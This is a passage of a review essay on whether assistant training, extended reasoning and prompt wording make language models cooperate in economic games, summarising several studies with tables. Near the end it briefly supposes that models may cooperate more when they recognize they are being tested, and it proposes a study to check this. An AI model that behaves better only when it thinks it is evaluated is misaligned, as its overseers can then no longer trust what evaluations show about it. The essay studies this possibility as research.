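Predicting is also different from playing. Someone can expect a partner to retaliate and still choose to forgive, and a model that played the equilibrium perfectly would poorly predict people who don't. The set-up blurs this distinction somewhat. A base model continues the transcript of a game, in which the next move belongs to a person, but an assistant given the same transcript may answer with the move it would make itself. If so, some of its errors reflect how it would play. This is probably not the whole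 explanation, because base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 when the researchers explicitly asked the models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar gap in a much larger collection of nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models predicted individual responses worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison, and the gap grew across four generations of Qwen models. The average effects are small, around 0.1 standard deviations for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The study's measure penalises confident mistakes, but overconfidence alone would not explain the gap, because the post-trained models' most likely answers were also right less often than the base models'.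 Binz and colleagues saw the loss in every domain they examined, which seems to conflict with the aligned models' better results in one-shot games and lotteries. The different measures may explain some of this, since a correlation with average choice rates doesn't test whether a model gets the spread of individual answers right.

### Whether assistant training makes agents nicer

Neither line of work supports the claim that assistant training makes agents generally nicer. In *COOPSHIFT*, cooperation falls on average from stage to stage. Doubts about the base models make that fall hard to interpret, but they aren't evidence of a general rise. Comparing SFT models with aligned models avoids most of those doubts, because both have learned to follow instructions, and in that comparison cooperation increases mostly in single decisions. Shapira and colleagues found that post-training changes a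 model's predictions of how people will behave, and that in one-shot games it shifts those predictions towards self-interested play.

The two studies seem to disagree about how base models use a record of past play. In self-play, base models hardly reacted to a longer record, but as predictors they did best when there was a record to use. The difference in methods probably explains much of this. Reading off probabilities can reveal what a base model has learned about reciprocity without requiring it to follow instructions, write a rationale and select a label. Small base models may therefore have learned a good deal about how people respond to betrayal and forgiveness that does not appear in their own play. In that case, *COOPSHIFT* is better evidence of how post-training changes usable behaviour than of what the base models had learned.

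The effect of SFT also depends on what the training examples contain. *The Memory Curse* fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With eighty visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training. The examples were selected for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. In either case, a modest amount of SFT raised cooperation about as much as SFT had lowered it in some of the *COOPSHIFT* families. The reductions in those families therefore reflect the examples their developers used rather than a general effect of SFT.

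Assistant training could still make larger models more cooperative, or have that effect in other settings. In simulated military crises, for example, the most aggressive model was a base model. The models that people use as agents are also far larger than 8 billion parameters, and developers have trained them on different data. But given the checkpoint results, anyone who attributes a released model's generosity to its assistant training has to explain why the same kind of training so often had the opposite effect in small models. A cleaner test would shuffle the labels, give every checkpoint the same fixed partner, and include base models large enough to play the game properly.

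## Comparisons between released models

The checkpoint comparisons cover small models, and the companies behind the most capable agents rarely publish intermediate versions. To study larger models, researchers compare released models, usually a reasoning model with a conventional chat model. Both have had assistant training, but the reasoning model has typically also had extensive outcome-based reinforcement learning. If assistant training produces cooperation and later outcome-based training reduces it, reasoning models should cooperate less than chat models.

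In the best-known comparisons they do, but it is much less clear that their training is the reason.

### Five pairs of models in six games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who took their time. Later experiments on people have had mixed results. Li and Shirado asked whether language models show the same pattern, using five pairs that compare models with and without extended thinking. Three pairs are separate products: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking from Google, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. The other two, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, are single models that can run with extended thinking off or on.

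Three of the six games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, one player decides how many of 100 points to give to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. In the public goods game, each of four players keeps 100 points or puts them into a pot that doubles. The prompts set no goal and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows the percentage of points given in the dictator game and the cooperation rate in the other two, with the conventional version first.

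| Pair | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

Every reasoning version was less generous in every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen went from always cooperating to never cooperating, while Claude hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 defected 97% of the time without extended reasoning, so conventional chat models are not necessarily cooperative.

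The other three games measure willingness to punish. In the ultimatum game, the model names the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, the model has the same choice, but with a player who has taken points from somebody else. The last two columns show how often the model punished, in percent.

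| Pair | Lowest acceptable offer | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking off → on | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

With reasoning, the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models punished less, although Google's difference in the ultimatum game was negligible. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less often when the model itself was the victim, but they demanded more in the ultimatum game and punished slightly more often on behalf of others. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning's effect on punishment may depend on how each company implements it.

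These results also fit badly with "calculated greed", because a player who cared only about points would have little reason to give up 6 of them to penalize a stranger. DeepSeek-R1 did so every time, although it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game.

The cooperative choice was always Option A, and so was the choice to punish, a design flaw that affects both tables. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of its 400 two-option decisions, and Claude without extended thinking picked it in 388. A habit of choosing the first option would look like both generosity and norm enforcement. Such a habit can't explain all the results, since the dictator game has no options to order and every reasoning version gave less there too. Li and Shirado recommend randomizing the order in future work.

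Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, in every possible mix of the two. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. A group could gain at most 4,000 points over keeping all its points, because each contribution of 100 added 100 to the group's total. Every additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, by keeping its own points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then cut its contributions, and cut them faster when more of its partners were o1 agents. o1 cooperated slightly more when grouped with GPT-4o, but not enough to compensate. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

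### A public goods game with a choice of institution

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a longer public goods game from an experiment with people. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then decided how many tokens to contribute to its institution's pool. An agent that contributed c tokens in an institution with n members earned

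20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / n.

With all seven agents in one institution, an agent got back only about 0.23 for each token it contributed. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 more tokens on one another. Each token either added 1 to another member's payoff or removed 3. The prompts gave the rules but no goal. The researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

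In the table, a high contributor gives at least 15 tokens and a free-rider gives at most 5. The last three columns are percentages of decisions.

| Model | Average contribution | Joined sanctioning institution | High contributors | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100 | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59 | 83 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 53 | 0 |
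| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70 | 66 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 11 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48 | 44 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 24 | 69 |

The four conventional models never free-rode, and their contributions held up or grew over the game. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions collapsed towards zero, o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly contributed a fixed, middling amount, and the remaining two switched between cooperation and defection. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every language model rewarded more often than it punished.

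On average, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning itself undermined cooperation. This is weak evidence, because the high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each, for budget reasons. The seven agents in a run also react to one another, so a run is closer to a single observation than to 105 separate decisions. The high-effort group earned about 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 that each would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone, probably because of tokens lost to punishment.

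Each agent had to justify its decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications by type. Agents in the increasingly cooperative groups, the conventional models, appealed to cooperation 63 percentage points more often than agents whose contributions collapsed. The defecting agents more often cited the Nash equilibrium (by 32 points), the benefits of free-riding (28) and a wish to avoid complexity (27). In one published example, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

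Llama-3.3-70B's published example is closer to this than one might expect. It contributed everything to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each token it contributed lowered its own payoff by about three quarters of a token, unless other members rewarded it. Llama did mention possible rewards, which are a sound selfish reason to contribute, but its claim that increasing the project's earnings would increase its own payoff was mostly a miscalculation. Some of the conventional models' cooperation may come from similar mistakes. An agent's stated reason may also have little to do with what produced its choice.

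### Recent models defect with or without reasoning

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and a later version of Qwen3-30B. They also tested one older model, GPT-4o, from May 2024. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a small traveler's dilemma and a trust game in which both players move at once. Gemini without reasoning had to answer directly, while all the others, including GPT-4o, wrote out their reasoning first.

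All the recent models defected in single-shot games, usually 100% of the time, whether or not they were reasoning models. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in roughly 80% of cases. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies may now train all their models, including those they don't sell as reasoning models, on reasoning traces, the written-out reasoning of earlier models.

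The prompt is another possible explanation. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximize its own points, which neither of the other two studies did. A helpful assistant that follows this instruction will defect. In Li and Shirado's experiment, Qwen3-30B without extended thinking cooperated in all 100 prisoner's dilemmas. In *CoopEval*, the model's successor was told to maximize points and to reason first, and it defected consistently. Any of these changes could be responsible, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are less cooperative by default.

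GPT-4o received the same instruction but still cooperated half the time, which may reflect confusion about when randomizing helps rather than a more persistent kindness. Agents in *CoopEval* could submit a probability for each action instead of a single choice. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that one action was best whatever the other player did, then submitted a random mixture to "stay unpredictable".

### Making cooperation pay

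*CoopEval* was designed mainly to test four mechanisms that give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. With these payoffs, cooperating with a Grim Trigger partner is worthwhile when the probability of another round exceeds 0.5. Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's recent record. In an extended version, players also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.

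Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for anyone who delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating and at most 1 by choosing your own move. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, which you would have done anyway.

Contracts change the payoffs through payments between players. For example, if a defector has to pay a cooperator 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice. For both mediation and contracts, the agents themselves wrote proposals and voted on them.

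Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under mediation, contracts, repetition and the extended form of reputation. Where the game repeats, the chance of further rounds must be high enough. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after the population has adapted, as explained below.

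| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | not available |
| Reputation, extended record | 23 | not available |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only about a third in the other two games. Reputation worked poorly. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and more information reduced cooperation further, much as in the memory curse.

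The models most often explained their choices under these mechanisms by citing their own payoff and equilibrium play. Models that defected in every one-shot game could therefore cooperate for selfish reasons once cooperation raised their own payoff. A low cooperation rate in a one-shot dilemma is weak evidence of how such an agent will behave under a contract.

### What happens when users switch models

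To see which models would last, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually move to whatever earns more. All models start with equal shares, and at each of 1,000 steps

new share of model i ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the model's average payoff against the current mix. If one model keeps earning 0.4 points less than another, the ratio of its share to the other's falls by about 4% per step, and to less than a fiftieth of its starting value after 100 steps.

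Without a mechanism, this process eliminates the more cooperative agents. GPT-4o disappears because the others exploit it, and the average payoff falls from 7 to 2 on the scale above. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation rises to 90–100% because cooperative agents do better. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for reputation, where partners change too often to calculate a payoff for each match-up.

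GPT-4o does badly even when the mechanisms reward cooperation. Against the final population it scores only 25 under mediation and 37 under contracts, partly because it doesn't delegate consistently. It cooperates too much when cooperation lowers its score and too little when cooperation would raise it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a milder problem under contracts, where it is sometimes too generous. It scores 56 in the equal mix, but 80 once agents that occasionally defect have become rare.

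The simulation changes only how many users each model has. It therefore shows how market selection, but not further training, could affect cooperative models.

### Whether outcome-based training lowers cooperation

In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because reinforcement learning has taught them human prosocial values. This is essentially the assistant-training explanation. They trace the greed to reasoning techniques that researchers first developed for beating people at zero-sum games such as poker. This explanation of the greed seems doubtful, since reasoning models are also trained on mathematics problems, which involve no opponent.

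The simpler claim, that outcome-based reinforcement learning lowers cooperation, is also hard to test by comparing released models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December. Li and Shirado assume that models from one family share their base training and architecture, but outsiders can't check this for closed models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had no matched pairs. Their reasoning models all came from OpenAI, and their conventional models came from three companies. Differences in size, data and release date could each account for some of the gap in cooperation.

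Li and Shirado's most informative experiment avoids these problems because it uses GPT-4o alone. They asked it to write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop came by five or six. o1 cooperated 20% of the time in the same game. So prompting produced 63 of the 76 points that separate GPT-4o from o1, without changing the model's parameters. The remaining 13 points could come from training or from any other difference between the two products. Each figure is based on 100 trials, so the true size of that remaining gap might be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points.

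In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o gave an answer and was then told to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut cooperation by more than half. This result is weaker evidence, because a request to reconsider may suggest to an assistant that its first answer was wrong.

Each Claude and Qwen pair also compares a single model with extended thinking off and on. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 0% of the time with extended thinking. Both modes use the same parameters, so differently trained parameters can't explain the drop. Qwen still cooperated every time without extended thinking, whatever reasoning training it had received, which counts against the idea that such training simply replaces a generous disposition with a selfish one. However, Alibaba may have trained the two modes to behave differently.

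Longer reasoning may instead just help a model see the dominant move. In the dictator game, giving points away obviously leaves you with fewer, so the amount given mostly reflects willingness to share. o1 gave 42 points in that game and GPT-4o gave 50. This difference is much smaller than the drop in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the advantage of defecting takes some reasoning to see. But the dictator game also allows intermediate gifts. An agent that would like to give 42 points may well give 0 if its only options are 0 and 100, so the two-option games could exaggerate a modest loss of generosity.

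Gemini 3 Flash complicates this account because it defected even when it answered directly. Recent models may recognize the dominant move without writing out their reasoning, perhaps because of their training. The instruction to maximize points matters here too, because it defined which move counted as best.

A dominant move is right only for a player who wants points, and in the other two studies the models had to supply that goal themselves. In one of GPT-4o's five-step answers, the last step was "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest", although the prompt had not asked for either. The model seems to have treated the game as an exercise with a correct answer and adopted the textbook assumption that players are self-interested. Training on problems with checkable answers could plausibly strengthen that habit. However, mathematics and coding stages changed cooperation rather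 little in the one model family that *COOPSHIFT* followed through them. Testing the idea properly requires experiments that vary the training reward while holding the model fixed.

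## Whether cooperation holds across wordings, tasks and partners

Researchers can test whether cooperation is stable across wordings and tasks by using a released model without training it further. Since the model stays the same, any systematic change in its behaviour comes from the situation.

### A rewritten prompt reverses one answer

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The model had to state what it would do when moving first, when replying to cooperation and when replying to defection. It did this 50 times for each of six sets of payoffs. Its answers could be at most 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning.

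The researchers tried two versions of the system prompt, the text that sets up the conversation. One reproduced the instructions from an earlier experiment with people, and the other was a shorter version refined for language models. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o, original instructions | GPT-4o, refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30 | 95 | 97 |
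| After the other player cooperated | 31 | 95 | 98 |
| After the other player defected | 6 | 95 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o behaves similarly under both prompts. That is fair for the first two decisions and for their trust and ultimatum games, where the rates hardly changed. But the refined prompt changed how GPT-4o replies to defection, and so whether a selfish partner gains by exploiting it. In one version of the game, T, R, P and S were 90, 45, 15 and 10. With the original instructions, a selfish first mover would earn more by defecting (90) than by cooperating (45). With the refined prompt, cooperating would still earn 45, but defecting would earn only 15.

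It is hard to say which change did this. The refined prompt left out most of the description of the laboratory and the random pairing, raised the value of a point from 0.17 euros to 0.50 dollars, and added a line telling the model to decide "based on what you think will maximize your points". The value of a point probably matters little, because raising it to 50 or 5,000 dollars left the rate of cooperation after defection at 8% and 4%. The added line could explain why the model stopped rewarding defectors, but not why it went on rewarding cooperators, since defecting against a cooperator earns more.

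The answer format may have contributed to GPT-4o's cooperation. The model answered each question with 1 or 0, and 1 always meant cooperation. The first sample answer in the prompt was to cooperate when moving first, cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. GPT-4o played the same way with the refined prompt. It did not simply copy the sample, because its guesses about other players differed from those in the sample. But a model with a weak grasp of the game could rely on such an example.

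A further experiment makes it more likely that GPT-4o had a weak grasp of the game. When the prompt told it to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible for itself, it cooperated 66% of the time as first mover and 100% of the time after its partner cooperated. Its cooperation after its partner defected rose from 2% to 34%, even though cooperating with a defector loses points. Neither kindness nor selfishness produces that pattern. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, cooperated about 2% of the time or less in all three situations with the refined prompt, like the reasoning models in the previous section. Lu and colleagues took GPT-4o's inconsistency as a reason to fine-tune it towards chosen preferences instead of relying on prompts.

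### Playing a greedy bargainer

A model that cooperates by default might also resist instructions to be selfish. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested for this resistance in 2,700 ultimatum games among six models. Prompts assigned each player a greedy, fair or selfless character. The two players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide 10 dollars. After each refusal the proposer made a new offer, and if they never agreed, both got nothing.

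Models playing greedy proposers picked a greedy strategy from a menu in 896 of 899 opening proposals. Yet they settled for 60% to 64% of the money on average, while Yadav and colleagues had assumed that a greedy person would demand at least 70%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on human preferences limits how far a model will go in acting out an extreme character.

The design can't test this suggestion because it includes no base models. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and say they cannot rule out an influence from the pretraining data. The comparison with the 70% norm is also flawed, because the norm was for opening demands, whereas 60% to 64% is what greedy proposers had when the bargaining ended. An agent that opens at 80% and concedes some of it to avoid ending with nothing is still bargaining greedily. This mismatch doesn't fully explain the gap, since greedy proposers'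 opening demands also missed their norm by more than fair proposers' did.

The selfless players are harder for the hypothesis to explain. They too fell short of their norm, keeping more in their opening proposals than the researchers expected of a selfless person. If training simply made models generous, this should have been the easiest role. The models seem to move towards an equal split from both sides. Assistant training could cause this by discouraging extremes, but so could training on human text, in which splitting money equally is the obvious solution to many problems.

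### Paying to prevent a loss that cannot happen

If equal division is a habit, it should persist when dividing the cost equally makes no sense. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game earlier researchers designed to study collective decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round each player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a common pool, which has to reach 120 by the end. If it does, players keep the units they did not contribute. If it falls short, they all lose those units with probability p.

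If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Paying is therefore better for the group, on average, only when

20 > 40(1 − p), that is, when p > ½.

The researchers ran the game at eleven levels of risk (p), from 0 to 1, with groups of six copies of one model. They used one model from each of five companies. Two situations show whether a model is responding to the stakes or contributing out of habit. When p is 0, a contribution lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody, because there is no loss to prevent. When p is below 1, the same is true once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. In these situations, neither caution nor concern for the group is a reason to contribute.

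The table shows the average total contribution per player, out of 40. The first two columns are for the basic prompt, which did not state the player's goal. The last three are for a neutrally worded prompt that included the words "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% | Goal stated, 90% |
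|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the basic prompt, four of the five models paid about as much when there was no risk of loss as when a loss was likely. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk but its usual share at every positive risk. Human groups playing by the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

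Gemini agents show that an agent can look cooperative just by dividing a target into equal shares. A target of 120 units shared among six players over ten rounds comes to 2 units each per round, and Gemini agents almost always contributed exactly that, at every level of risk. Their groups reached the target in every game, so an evaluation that counted successes would give them a perfect score. But at 10% risk, each agent kept 20 units when it could have expected to keep 36 by contributing nothing. Self-play at a single level of risk can hide this problem. At 90% risk, for example, a group that weighed the stakes could contribute exactly the same amounts as a group that only divided the target.

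The prompt had contained two hints at an equal split, but removing them did not reduce any model's contributions. Removing the name of the game and the statement that the group "must" reach the target also had little effect, and the same four models still contributed 18 units or more at zero risk. When the prompt stated that the goal was the model's own payoff, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk, and Qwen contributed far less than before. These models may have treated reaching the target as their task until the prompt gave them another one, which is how an obliging assistant might read the rules. Huynh and colleagues mention post-training as one of several possible explanations. They tried only one phrasing of the goal and never made the group's payoff the goal, so the effect could come from having any explicit goal or from being told to be selfish.

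Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to the full share at high risk. Claude and Gemini contributed the full share whenever there was any risk. Extreme caution could justify that, since a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing. Ignorance of the incentives is a less likely explanation. In separate questions during games with the basic prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two plans had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk even though their contributions did not.

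### Changing the partners

Huynh and colleagues then placed one model with five scripted partners, who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. The group fails when the partners always pay 0 and succeeds when they always pay 4, whatever the model pays, so the model's best response in both cases is to keep everything. No model did so consistently. Models played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was also the equal share.

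A model that hasn't been told its partners follow a script may reasonably contribute something at first to find out how they behave. Contributions after the outcome is settled are harder to justify. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly stopped contributing at that point, but Qwen and Grok wasted another 8 to 16 units per game on average. Arithmetic errors could explain some of this waste, because the prompt listed past contributions without giving their total.

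The models reacted to their partners, though by simple rules. For every model except Grok, when partners contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in the model's contributions, and the level of risk accounted for at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best response, risk would have accounted for half of the variation.

The equal split proved fragile when groups mixed different models. Qwen typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which leaves a group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent with 118 units, just below the target. Such groups succeeded in 11 of 30 games, although groups of six Gemini agents never failed. With five generous Grok agents as partners, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, and Claude and Gemini also contributed less than an equal share, mainly because they stopped once the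 pool was full. A model's contribution in self-play is therefore a poor guide to what it will contribute alongside other models.

Population size can also affect which model spreads. In a simulation where agents copy whichever model earns more, copying favoured Qwen in a population of six, because the player who contributes least within a group always keeps the most. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked the model at random. In a population of thirty, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

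### From games to scientific teamwork

These results count against a fixed willingness to cooperate, but models could still differ in lasting ways. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, provide the best evidence that they do. They tested 41 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six games. Each model then staffed four teams, responsible for data, modelling, evaluation and writing, which shared one budget to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness, checking accuracy against known correct findings.

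The researchers tested whether behaviour in the games predicted these scores across 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions. They controlled for the model's size, whether it was a reasoning variant, and its results on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics. These controls matter because a more able model could do well in both the games and the reports without being more cooperative. The table gives the predicted change in score when a game measure rises by one standard deviation.

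| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution, collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawal, O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Amount taken, common pool with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution to own group, public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

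Only one of the eighteen intervals includes zero, the one for the ordinary common pool and completeness. Few studies connect play in these games with performance in a long, very different task, and here the connection holds after controlling for several kinds of ability. A second prompt template for the games gave similar results. Both findings suggest that a model's play reflects something lasting about the model as well as the wording of one prompt.

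It is less clear whether what persists is a general disposition to cooperate. If it were, more cooperative choices in the games should predict better teamwork fairly consistently. But models that gave more to their own group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. More effort in the weakest-link game predicted more accurate reports, but also lower-quality and less complete ones.

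Only the O-Ring measure gives a result in the same direction for all three scores. In that game, ten players in two teams each withdraw 0 to 10 units from a shared pool to improve their work, and pay for what they withdraw. The project succeeds only if both teams produce enough. Under the standard payoffs, everyone does best when each player withdraws 6. If all withdraw 5, the project fails, and if all withdraw 10, it succeeds but they pay for more than they need. Withdrawing more can therefore mean doing one's part or wasting resources, but the regression treats every extra unit alike. The game also tests coordination more than willingness to give something up, because when everyone else withdraws 6, even a selfish player should do the same to keep the project from failing.

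Some effect sizes also look suspicious. An increase of 0.651 in quality would move a report across two thirds of the scale. The nearly opposite figure for the common pool with sanctions suggests that the two measures overlap heavily and that the regression does not separate them well. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as sensitivity to punishment, which is possible, but the overlap alone could produce it.

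The printed intervals are also probably much too narrow. Each model has one set of game scores but contributes about 85 observations, and the paper's equation has no term for what is peculiar to each model. If one model happens to write good reports for an unrelated reason, the analysis counts that accident about 85 times. The regression also includes eleven characteristics of each model but covers only 41 models. Kumar and colleagues claim only a predictive association, since some other ability could explain both sets of results.

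Teamwork of this kind involves little temptation to act selfishly. The agents all work on one project, which fails if the budget runs out, and the instructions include no private reward for overspending. A good team therefore needs competence and coordination, but not necessarily a willingness to sacrifice anything. Temptation made a large difference in the games. In the weakest-link game, a player earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort, so matching a hard-working group is also the selfish choice. Play came close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time in that game, but 2.4% of the time in the public goods game and 0.5% in the ordinary common pool, where each player gains by taking more.

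The comparison also complicates the previous section's account of reasoning. Across the six games, reasoning variants were not credibly further from the best joint outcome than other models, and asking a model to reason step by step had no measurable effect. Asking it to consider what the other players were thinking brought play slightly closer to that outcome. In the scientific work, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by only 0.023 and improved no other measure.

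### Internal features and test recognition

Researchers can't tell from a model's choices alone what produced them, so they also look inside the model. One method compares the model's internal activity when it gives a lot in the dictator game with its activity when it gives little, and finds the direction in which they differ. Researchers then push the activity along that direction during new games. If the model gives more, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that activity along that direction helps to cause giving.

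Finding such a feature would not show which training stage produced it. A base model needs some representation of generosity to continue stories about generous people. Assistant training could make that representation more active by default, connect it to new situations, or leave it unchanged. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to look for the feature in the base model and each later checkpoint, and measure how strongly it affects giving in each.

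Models may also cooperate more when they recognize a test, perhaps because they expect to be judged. The experiments in this section offer only hints. Kumar and colleagues used one template with the rules of a game and another that introduced "a group decision-making study", and the results barely differed. In their prompt with a stated goal, Huynh and colleagues told the models that they were in a paid experiment. Most contributed less, but the same sentence told them to care only about their own cash, which may explain the drop. Neither comparison is adequate, because every version looks like an exercise. A proper test would present the same choice in an announced experiment and in what appears to be real work, and check separately whether the model could tell the difference.

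## Conflict avoidance in simulated crises

A model that refuses to launch missiles may still bargain hard, because avoiding conflict only requires not taking certain actions, while cooperating in a social dilemma requires giving something up. Assistant training is more directly relevant to avoiding conflict than to cooperating, because violence was a common topic in the harmlessness part of the data that Chehbouni and colleagues audited, and bargaining was not. A model could learn from such data to avoid violent output without coming to prefer any particular outcome to a crisis.

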